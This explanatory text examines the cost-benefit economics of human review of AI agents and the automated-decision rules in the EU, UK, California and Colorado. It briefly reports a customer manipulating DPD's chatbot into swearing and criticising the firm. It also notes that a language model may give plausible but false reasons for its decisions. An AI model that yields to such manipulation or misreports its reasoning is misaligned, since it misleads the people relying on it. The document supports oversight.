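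Blind second review uses real cases to estimate how many errors a reviewer catches. Two employees check the same refunds without seeing each other's decisions, and the second doesn't see the agent's recommendation either. If the second employee finds 35 wrong refunds and the first had stopped 28 of them, the first employee's catch rate is about 0.8. This estimate is too high if both employees tend to miss the same kinds of error, such as refunds backed by skilfully forged receipts, because errors that both miss aren't counted.

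Time per case can show that an employee isn't really reviewing the cases. If a proper check takes six minutes and the median review takes 20 seconds, the employee can't be reading the evidence. A long review proves less, because the employee may have just left the case open.

The ICO's *Human review* advises organisations to log when reviewers challenge or override a decision and what they considered. It also suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a checkpoint with few overrides may still be necessary for audit or accountability. He adds that the firm should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

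### From 31 caught errors to a new cut-off

Suppose the retailer plants 50 wrong refunds and its employees catch 31. The estimated catch rate is 31/50, or 0.62, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 0.48 to 0.74. The assumed rate of 0.8 is above this interval, so it was probably too high.

The table puts these values into the retailer's formula, with a review cost of $4 and no wrongful blocks.

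| Catch rate (d) | Review a $20 loss when p is below | Review a $200 loss when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 (low end) | 0.58 | 0.958 |
| 0.62 (estimate) | 0.68 | 0.968 |
| 0.74 (high end) | 0.73 | 0.973 |
| 0.80 (earlier assumption) | 0.75 | 0.975 |

For L = $200, the cut-off falls only from 0.975 to 0.968, but the value of the reviews falls much more. If 1,000 refunds each have a 95% chance of being right, reviewing them all with d = 0.8 saves the retailer $4,000 compared with paying them all automatically. With d = 0.62, employees miss 19 of the 50 wrong refunds and the saving is $2,200. At the low end of the interval, it is $800. Reviewing these refunds still saves money across the whole interval, but much less than the retailer had planned.

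The retailer has to use valid refunds to measure wrongful blocks, because the test doesn't measure them. If employees block one valid refund in 20 and each block costs $60, the cut-off for L = $200 falls further, from 0.968 to 0.945.

The retailer might then try to raise the catch rate, for instance by having employees record their own decision before they see the agent's. If employees catch 36 of the next 50 planted errors, the improvement could easily be luck. The retailer would need roughly 360 planted errors to narrow the margin of error to about five percentage points either way. Each review takes $3.50 of an employee's time, so the reviews would cost about $1,260.

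## Reputation, liability, review costs and competition

In the retailer's calculations so far, a wrong $200 refund costs about $200. A mistake can cost the retailer much more if the customer sues or tells a newspaper, or nothing if the harmed customer gives up. Reputation and liability raise L, which favours more review, while the cost of employees' time and competition from cheaper rivals favour less.

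### Putting a figure on brand harm

A manager can't enter "harm to the brand" into a formula, but can divide it into parts. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI agent wrongly refuses a valid $200 claim.

| Part of the loss | Basis for the estimate | Expected cost per wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds and compensation | 40% of customers complain and get a $10 voucher on top of the refund | $4 |
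| Lost customers | An extra 20% stop buying, and each would have brought in $150 of profit | $30 |
| Legal cost | One in 200 goes to a small-claims court, at $1,200 in fees and staff time | $6 |
| Press attention | No usable record | Unknown |

The table excludes the $200 itself because the retailer owed it anyway. The retailer can estimate the first three parts from its own records. To estimate lost customers, it should compare later orders from people whose claims the agent wrongly refused with later orders from similar people whose claims it paid, since some customers would have left regardless. The legal estimate is less certain because it may depend on a handful of disputes.

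Most firms have had too few bad news stories to estimate the cost of the next one, but the retailer can again use the break-even loss. If the agent is right on 95% of its refusals, a $4 review with a catch rate of 0.8 breaks even when the loss from a wrong refusal, L, is $100. The known parts of that loss add up to $40, so press attention would have to add an average of $60 per wrong refusal. If one wrong refusal in 10,000 became a national story, that story would have to cost the retailer $600,000 for the reviews to break even.

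The AI errors that get the most press attention aren't necessarily those with the most money at stake. Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* describes how the shopping assistant of Australia's largest supermarket chain talked about its mother, apparently because of scripts written years earlier. Woolworths removed the scripts after customers complained. In tests, the assistant also gave wrong prices for basic items. The remarks about a mother cost shoppers nothing but became a meme and got more attention than the wrong prices, which could cost shoppers money and expose Woolworths to claims under consumer law.

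Mint recounts another case, from January 2024, in which a customer of the UK parcel firm DPD couldn't get help with a missing parcel. He got the company's chatbot to swear and write a poem criticising DPD, and the exchange went viral. DPD disabled the chatbot shortly afterwards. Giving customers a quick way to reach an employee might have prevented this, and it would have cost far less than having someone approve every reply.

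### Air Canada's liability for its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from that reply gave the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

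Moffatt relied on an answer from the chatbot that no one had reviewed. A limit on payments would not have stopped the answer, because the chatbot made no payment.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled against the airline over inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for that information. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this a "remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but did not say that a person had to check each answer.

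The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages and C$161.14 in interest and fees. The airline paid about a quarter more than the loss it had caused Moffatt, and its staff also spent time on months of emails and the dispute. The damage to its reputation has lasted longer, and journalists still use the case as a warning. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) gives the cost as $880, which is the amount Moffatt claimed.

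Before the ruling, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Correcting the source of the error makes more sense here than reviewing each reply, because one employee who checks the chatbot's answers on refund policy can prevent the same mistake in thousands of later conversations.

The decision does not bind courts in other countries, but the Australian regulator takes a similar view. According to Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots*, the regulator has warned that companies may face penalties if AI-generated answers mislead consumers, and refund rights are a particular risk. The hardware chain Bunnings tightened its safeguards after its assistant gave step-by-step instructions for replacing the plug on an extension cord, a job that is illegal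 for unlicensed people to do in Queensland. The retailer with the refund agent should therefore classify statements as well as payments, and hold for human sign-off any reply about safety or legal rights that goes beyond approved text.

### Klarna's partial return to people

The Swedish payments company Klarna launched an AI customer-service assistant in early 2024. According to OpenAI, which supplied the model, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats and equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. It replied to customers without an employee approving each message, and could also manage refunds and returns.

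In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality, Ivanova reports. He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person, and TechSpot quotes him citing the brand as a reason. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained about generic answers and that Klarna had lost employees with years of knowledge about the company.

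The change was smaller than many headlines suggested. heise online's *After AI offensive* notes that Klarna had kept several thousand human agents throughout. At first the company recruited only two freelancers, and a spokesperson said it was "very much still AI-first". The new scheme was partly meant to replace outsourced workers, according to Customer Experience Dive.

Klarna also didn't start reviewing the assistant's replies before they went out, but it promised customers a way to talk to a person. That option helps people who can tell that an answer is poor, but it would not have helped Moffatt, who had no reason to doubt the chatbot.

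By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, had saved $60 million and was satisfying customers as well as human agents did. Klarna's third-quarter spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million in a year, but the number of active users grew by 32%, so spending per user fell by about 10%, which is consistent with some savings. The savings are Klarna's own estimate, though, and Leggett wondered how much the company had managed its image before its stock-market listing that September. In its filing for the listing, Klarna put the assistant's savings at $39 million for 2024, which The Information considered small. None of these numbers shows how many customers left because of poor answers, which Klarna would need to know to calculate L.

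Ikea's main store operator, Ingka Group, used its savings differently. Its chatbot took over about 47% of customer enquiries, and it retrained many of the affected employees as interior-design advisers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. Ingka therefore kept people who knew its products and could help with difficult cases if the chatbot did worse than expected.

### Meta's account-recovery tool

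In 2026, a fault in Meta's AI-assisted system for recovering Instagram accounts let attackers take over accounts. The system sent password-reset links without a person's approval, and some went to email addresses that did not belong to the account holder. Meta's filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General lists 20,225 people affected, and dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the accounts as "potentially" compromised, so some may not have been taken over.

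A Meta lawyer said that the tool had worked as intended and that separate code had failed to compare the email addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). If so, a stricter confidence cut-off would not have prevented the hijackings, because the AI could interpret a request correctly and still send the link to the wrong person. The explanation did little to protect Meta's reputation, since the press reported the incident as a failure of its AI support.

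Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the links and required extra authentication for accounts that might be affected. It also said it would fix the address check before relaunching the tool. An automatic check is the right remedy, because software can easily compare two addresses and an employee might overlook a difference. People could still have limited the damage by inspecting a few resets each day, since the breach lasted more than six weeks and even a small daily sample might have included a link sent to the wrong address.

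### Review as a share of running costs

Human oversight accounts for 70–75% of the variable cost of running a bank's AI customer-service agent, according to a figure from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* that Wei You Pan cites in The Business Times. The model's tokens account for another 20–25%. Human review therefore looks like an obvious place to save money.

These percentages cover only the costs that rise with use, not fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight is a smaller share of the total. McKinsey, which advises companies on such projects, bases the figures on its own analysis and does not explain how it calculated them. It also says that token costs are far higher for coding agents, and that people may be less necessary where the work follows fixed rules.

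The figures still explain why a manager under pressure to save money looks at reviews first. If oversight makes up 72% of variable costs and tokens 23%, halving spending on oversight cuts those costs by 36%, while halving the price of tokens cuts them by less than 12%. Many managers are under this pressure. McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* cites a survey in which 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets. In another survey, a fifth said their organisations had limited the use of AI because of its running costs.

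As an organisation uses an AI agent for more cases, human reviews make up a larger share of the cost. In one McKinsey example, using an agent to sign up 2,500 new customers a year cost $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers raised the cost to only $15,000 to $20,000. The cost per customer fell from $4–6 to $3–4 because more customers shared the fixed costs. Each review takes an employee's time, so reviews don't become cheaper in the same way.

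McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer exceptions need a person and each review is simpler. A retailer could do this by connecting its agent to the carrier's delivery records, which would settle many doubtful claims. It could also lower the confidence level the agent needs to act without review. Both changes cut the cost of reviews, but the second also lets more mistakes through, and a manager who tracks only the number of escalations wouldn't see the difference.

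Automation can save a lot of money even with plenty of oversight. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee five to seven agents, and the cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to $10–30. McKinsey expects specialists to review 10–20% of runs in this kind of work. The illustration is based on benchmarks, so a bank would have to check whether its own savings are similar.

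Some firms expect to remove people anyway. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* cites research in which 57% of IT leaders expected to take humans out of the loop within a year. The author works for Extreme Networks, a networking vendor, and doesn't name the survey. The respondents may have meant that people would monitor agents instead of approving each action, which is what the author recommends. In the VentureBeat survey of changes to live software, by contrast, the share of organisations that let agents act on automated tests alone, or were preparing to, fell between July and August.

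Fear of falling behind rivals may push firms to automate before they know what automation is worth. Ivanova reports that in an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. IBM sells AI services, but this second result is unlikely to help it sell them.

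### When others bear part of the loss

A retailer that looks only at its own profit ignores the losses that fall on other people. Let L be the whole loss from a wrong action, including the customer's, and let s be the share that the retailer bears. The basic cut-off then becomes:

p < 1 − c/(dsL)

The table uses L = $200, c = $4 and d = 0.8.

| Retailer's share of the loss (s) | Review when p is below |
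|---|---|
| 1 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.025 or less | no review pays |

Halving the retailer's share of the loss lowers the cut-off from 0.975 to 0.95. If the agent is 96% likely to be right about a claim, a $4 review prevents $6.40 of expected loss, so it is worth doing overall. A retailer that bears half the loss gains only $3.20 from the review and skips it. Over 1,000 such claims, the retailer saves a net $800 by skipping the reviews, and its customers lose an extra $3,200.

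Liability can sharply raise s, the share of the loss that the organisation bears, in a single case. Air Canada had offered Moffatt, a passenger, a C$200 coupon for a loss of C$650.88, so it would have borne at most 31% of the loss. The tribunal's order raised the airline's share to 125%, including interest and fees. But many passengers in the same position would never file a claim. If only one in ten did, and the airline paid the others nothing, it would bear about 12% of the total loss. Fines and press coverage can make up some of the difference.

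Insurance lowers s, the organisation's share of the loss. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that cover for losses from AI errors reached the Lloyd's of London insurance market in May 2025 through the company Armilla. If a retailer that bears the whole loss buys a policy that pays 80% of it, its share falls to 0.2 and its cut-off drops from 0.975 to 0.875. The insurer then pays for mistakes that the retailer no longer has a reason to prevent. An insurer could raise the premium or require human review as a condition of cover. But a reviewer who approves everything would meet a requirement for sign-off alone, so the insurer would learn more from the measured catch rate.

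### Competing with a less cautious firm

Suppose two retailers sell the same goods at the same price, and each receives 1,000 claims a month. Both use an agent that decides claims correctly 96% of the time. Each wrong decision costs the retailer $100 and the customer $100. One retailer pays $4 to review each claim and catches 80% of the wrong decisions, while the other reviews none.

| | Cost of reviews | Retailer's losses | Retailer's total | Customers' losses |
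|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious retailer | $4,000 | $800 | $4,800 | $800 |
| Automated retailer | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

The automated retailer spends $800 a month less and can lower its prices. If shoppers compare only prices, the cautious retailer has to drop its reviews or accept a smaller profit, even though the reviews prevent more harm than they cost.

Shoppers may favour a cautious retailer if they can see that it is cautious, but they will learn little about this from their own orders. If the 1,000 claims come from 10,000 orders, the automated retailer makes 40 uncorrected mistakes and the cautious one makes eight, a difference of only 32 orders in 10,000. However, the cautious retailer doesn't need many extra orders. If each order brings in $10 of profit, 80 more a month, an increase of 0.8%, would cover the $800. It might win those orders by promising to compensate customers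 for any mistake, or it could gain them if a story about its rival's mistakes were widely shared.

A rival can also pressure a company to cut reviews by finding a cheaper way to do them. Suppose the automated retailer starts reviewing every claim for $2 each and catches the same share of errors. Its total cost falls to $2,800 a month, $2,000 less than that of the cautious retailer, which still pays $4 a review. The cautious retailer could save $800 a month immediately by dropping its reviews. Copying the cheaper method would save the full $2,000 and keep its customers protected, but the retailer might not be able to bear its higher costs long enough to make the change.

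McKinsey's *Agentic AI will shake up banking, shrinking global profit pools* predicts that AI agents will reduce banks' profits worldwide. If that happens, a bank will find it harder to pay for human reviews that its competitors skip.

Firms advertise human control, which suggests they expect customers to value it. The Paypers' *Adyen adds Klarna to AI agent checkout* describes a service in which an AI agent shops for a customer, who confirms each purchase before it goes through. Klarna's head of agent payments, Darren Moore, said consumers will adopt such shopping only if they keep the oversight they have elsewhere. He was promoting the product, and his statement is a prediction rather than a measurement of customer behaviour.

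Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* announces a personal assistant whose tasks include drafting email replies for the user's approval. These approvals cost Klarna very little because the customer does the reviewing. Customer review works well for purchases, since customers know what they want to buy. But it gives them more work, and they may approve things without reading them, as employees do.

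### When reviews harm customers

Human review takes up customers' time as well as employees'. Klarna told Customer Experience Dive that its assistant had improved response times by 82% and reduced repeat issues by 25%. These are the company's own figures, but customers would have waited longer if an employee had approved every reply.

A retailer can ignore what delays cost its customers, just as it can ignore their share of a loss. Suppose a review costs $3.50 in wages and holds a refund over a weekend, which costs the customer $6 because they need the money. If the retailer bears the whole $200 loss from a mistake, it will review every refund with p below 0.978. If it also counted the customer's $6, it would review only those with p below 0.941. Reviewing refunds between those two figures costs the retailer and the customer together more than it saves.

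Customers also pay for reviews through higher prices, and some services may never be offered if every case needs a specialist. McKinsey's example is personal support for well-off but not rich bank customers, which banks have found hard to justify at scale. If each request brought in $3, a $4 review would make the service unprofitable even if the agent never made a mistake. Pan would therefore keep human judgement for cases such as suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new recipients, and let agents assemble documents within tight permissions.

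A law that made both retailers review every claim would stop the less cautious one from undercutting the other, but it would also delay claims that the agent almost never gets wrong. Making retailers liable for their customers' losses would instead let each look for the cheapest way to prevent mistakes. But liability has little effect on a retailer whose customers don't notice the mistake or don't think a $200 claim is worth pursuing.

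## Privacy and automated-decision law

Suppose the retailer also uses software to screen applicants for warehouse jobs. A vendor's model scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and the software rejects everyone below 40. A good applicant who is wrongly rejected may lose a year's wages, but the retailer's own loss L may be only $5, because it usually has dozens of other good applicants. If a review costs $4 and has a catch rate of 0.8, no review is worth its cost to the retailer.

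Privacy law closes this gap without assigning a value to the applicant's loss. It requires a person to take part in some decisions, even if the retailer can show that its model is right 99.9% of the time. It lets software make other decisions alone if the applicant can have a person reconsider them afterwards.

Reviewing every rejection corrects far more mistakes than reviewing only on request. Suppose the software rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. If a recruiter reviews every rejection before it goes out, the reviews cost $4,000 and correct 40 mistakes. If the retailer reviews only on request, and one in ten rejected applicants asks, the reviews cost $400 and correct four. Each correction costs $100 either way. Review on request is better value only if wrongly rejected applicants ask more often than the rest, and few of them will know they have grounds to ask unless the retailer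 explains its decision.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour.

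Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. Article 22 therefore covers the warehouse rejection, but probably not a delay to a $20 refund.

Software may make such a decision alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
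- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

None of these exceptions fits hiring easily. An applicant who fears that refusing consent will end the application isn't choosing freely. The contract exception requires the automation to be necessary, which is hard to argue for 200 applications that a recruiter could read in a few days. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post has a better argument for letting software make the first selection.

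Even when the contract or consent exception applies, the company must protect the person's interests, at least by letting them obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* summarises the exceptions and safeguards. Article 22 also restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, to cases with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

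According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) reads Article 22 of the GDPR, on automated individual decision-making, as a prohibition in principle. A company therefore can't wait for a rejected applicant to complain before it looks for an exception. Before the Court adopted this reading, lawyers had disagreed for years about whether the prohibition applied from the start or each person had to invoke a right. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) sets out both readings.

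### SCHUFA and the score that decides

That ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for how likely people are to repay and supplies them to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman identified as OQ asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

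In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically, and refusing credit is clearly significant, so the dispute was about whether a score is a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

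Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection. The lender usually can't explain a score it didn't calculate, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to, because it hadn't made the decision.

The case concerned credit, but its reasoning also seems to fit a vendor that scores job applicants. Suppose 500 applicants score below 40, and a recruiter who must approve each rejection approves 495. A court could find that the retailer draws strongly on the score and that the recruiter's sign-off changes little. The vendor would then be making automated decisions too, and would need its own grounds for them.

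The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and the retailer can't solve the problem with a quota for overriding the score. A recruiter who advances one low-scoring applicant in five at random relies less on the score but hasn't assessed anybody. A better safeguard is for the recruiter to read the application and record a view before seeing the score. If that view then matches the score 95% of the time, the recruiter has at least reached it independently.

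### What the applicant is entitled to know

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU decided how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. The case involved Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated assessment of her credit standing. The contract would have cost €10 a month, so a person can have a right to an explanation even when little money is at stake.

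According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Handing over a formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it. The Court suggested that a company could instead say how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the retailer might tell an applicant who scored 31 that a forklift licence would have raised the score to 44.

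The words "actually applied" are a problem for systems built on language models. If the retailer asks the model why it rejected someone, the model will write a plausible reason, but that reason may not be what produced the score. The retailer can test that reason by rerunning the application with the licence added. If the score stays at 31, the reason was wrong.

A company that believes a full explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a data-protection authority or court, which balances the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The EU court's ruling also went against an Austrian provision that normally denied people access to such secrets, as datenschutz notizen notes. A retailer that buys a score should therefore have a contract that requires the vendor to supply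 the information needed to explain it.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

If Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, a company can avoid it by adding a person. The central legal question is then how much that person has to do, and the UK and California have both written an answer into their rules.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles on automated individual decision-making. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The articles don't list what a reviewer has to do, but ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

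The UK has also reversed its default rule and now lets companies use software alone to make most decisions that significantly affect people. The company must have an ordinary legal ground for using the data, tell people about the decision, and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The earlier, stricter rule still applies to decisions that rely wholly or partly on sensitive data. This matters in hiring because CVs often mention a trade union, a church group or an illness. A British employer that wants software to reject applicants without human involvement should keep such details out of the model.

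California's rules on automated decision-making technology cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

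A recruiter fails this test if they see only the score, or if they read everything but need a manager's permission to disagree. A log of very short review times would also be evidence of failure.

If no such reviewer takes part, the business must give notice before it uses the tool. It must also either let people opt out in favour of another process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. People can ask how the tool reached its result. These duties start on 1 January 2027 and apply only to certain businesses, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million or data on at least 100,000 consumers or households.

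In hiring, an employer need not offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess people's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Some rejected applicants in California will therefore have no right to a human decision at any stage. An employer that relies on this exception must compare results between groups.

### Colorado's law covers tools that only advise

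Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the earlier duties to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). The remaining duties are mostly notice, explanation and review.

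Colorado's law applies whenever a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Careful human review doesn't exempt a tool, so the retailer's model would count even if a recruiter spent an hour on every application. In California, by contrast, an employer can avoid most of the duties by giving reviewers real work to do.

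In Colorado, an employer must announce an automated hiring tool before using it. Rejection counts as an adverse outcome, so the employer has 30 days to send a rejected applicant an individual notice (National Law Review, *Multistage Notices Under Colorado’s Revamped AI Act*). The notice describes the decision in plain language, the tool's role in it, the personal data behind it and the applicant's rights (National Law Review, *Colorado’s SB 26-189*, 2026). The applicant can ask the employer to correct wrong data and seek review by a trained person with actual authority to override the output.

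Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. If each missing notice counted as a violation, a retailer that forgot 40 of them would risk up to $800,000 in fines, far more than the $160 it would cost to review those 40 rejections.

The detailed rules were still in draft in October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asks the state in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to delay the duties until at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objects that this offer doesn't bind later enforcement, and that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs. A delay would spare firms from building a process that the final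 rules might change, but applicants rejected in 2027 would not have the new rights.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds to the GDPR's rules on data by regulating AI systems as products. The Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Two of its articles deal with the people who oversee such systems.

Article 14 requires the company that supplies the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article specifically mentions automation bias.

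Under Article 26, the retailer, as deployer, would have to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. If the system appears to create a serious risk, the retailer must stop using it and inform the supplier.

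Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. A recruiter who watches a dashboard and can halt the screening might satisfy both, but the retailer would still break Article 22 of the GDPR by letting the software reject people on its own. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

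The EU postponed these duties in 2026. The EU institutions agreed on the change in May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as machinery. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

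### One rejection under five sets of rules

The table follows the applicant who scored 31. It assumes that the retailer is large enough for California's rules.

| Rules | May software reject the applicant alone? | What must a reviewer be able to do? | What can the applicant demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Only under one of the three exceptions | Decide on the application itself, without just confirming the score | Explanation, human intervention, a chance to respond and contest |
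| UK | Usually, unless the decision uses sensitive data | Take a meaningful part in the decision | Information, human intervention, a chance to respond and contest |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, after notice | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information and change the decision | Access to how the tool worked; an opt-out or appeal unless the hiring exception applies |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, after notice | Override the output, after training | Reasons within 30 days, correction of wrong data, human review |
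| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | The Act doesn't forbid it, but the GDPR still applies | Understand, disregard and reverse the output, and stop the system | Notice that the retailer uses the system |

A retailer that hires in all these places could run a separate process for each, or it could have a trained recruiter decide every rejection based on the full application and send reasons to everyone it rejects. The second option costs more per case but would meet most of the requirements in the table, and the retailer wouldn't have to work out which law covers an applicant who lives in one place and applies for work in another.

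### What review costs in privacy

If a retailer's software rejects a job applicant without human review, perhaps no employee reads the application. A human reviewer sees the applicant's work history and home address, and sometimes learns of an illness or a divorce. A blind second review, used to check the first reviewer's work, shows the same file to another employee. The GDPR requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a given purpose, so a retailer's duty to review applications doesn't justify opening every file to every recruiter.

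Limiting access reduces the exposure with little effect on the review. If five recruiters share 1,000 applications and each can open all of them, one stolen password exposes 1,000 people, compared with 20 if each recruiter can open only the 20 cases currently assigned to them. The system should also log who opened which file, so that the retailer can notice a recruiter looking up a neighbour. The retailer can plant errors in invented applications, so that no real applicant's data is exposed.

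Software can redact names, photographs, addresses and birth dates before the recruiter sees an application, which removes some of the details that invite discrimination. But redaction can also remove evidence the recruiter needs to correct the model's mistake. Suppose the model marks an applicant down for an eight-month gap in employment, and her covering letter explains that she was having cancer treatment. If the software redacts health information, the recruiter sees an unexplained gap and confirms the rejection.

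The retailer can first give the recruiter a redacted file and let them open a hidden passage by recording a reason. In an appeal, the reviewer should see everything the applicant has chosen to send, because applicants can't fully exercise their right to give their point of view if software deletes part of it.

Replacing names with numbers doesn't free the retailer from privacy law. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same coded data may be personal data for one organisation and not for another. They can remain personal data for the company that controls them and for contractors that process them on its behalf, though perhaps not for an independent recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. An outsourced review team would normally be such a contractor. Hiding the names still protects applicants if a reviewer leaks a file.

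Keeping records of reviews also means keeping personal data for longer. Colorado requires deployers to keep records for at least three years after a decision. A retailer could store the score, the evidence the recruiter used and the reasons in a separate archive, and end recruiters' access to the job application.

### Should the rules be looser?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critical paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. Under the proposal, a company that met the article's conditions could automate a decision even if a person could have made it. An employer whose recruiters could have read the applications themselves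 would therefore have a stronger case for using the contract exception.

The change had not become law by late 2026, so Article 22 still applied in its original form. An early draft by the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Summaries of that position by the Society for Computers & Law and by White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, list many changes to the GDPR but none to its rules on automated decisions. White adds that negotiations on the final text must wait for the European Parliament's position, so the proposal could still return.

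Supporters of looser rules can point to the poor record of human reviewers and to the European Commission's hiring experiment, in which a fair model removed the professionals' bias. Clearer permission to automate decisions might also encourage firms to be open about automation that they now disguise by having a recruiter click to approve the result. According to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the Commission maintains that it doesn't intend to weaken protections.

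EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change could matter even if the three conditions stay the same, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and a company that relies on one has to justify it. Companies could find the same conditions easier to meet if the law treated them as the terms of a permission.

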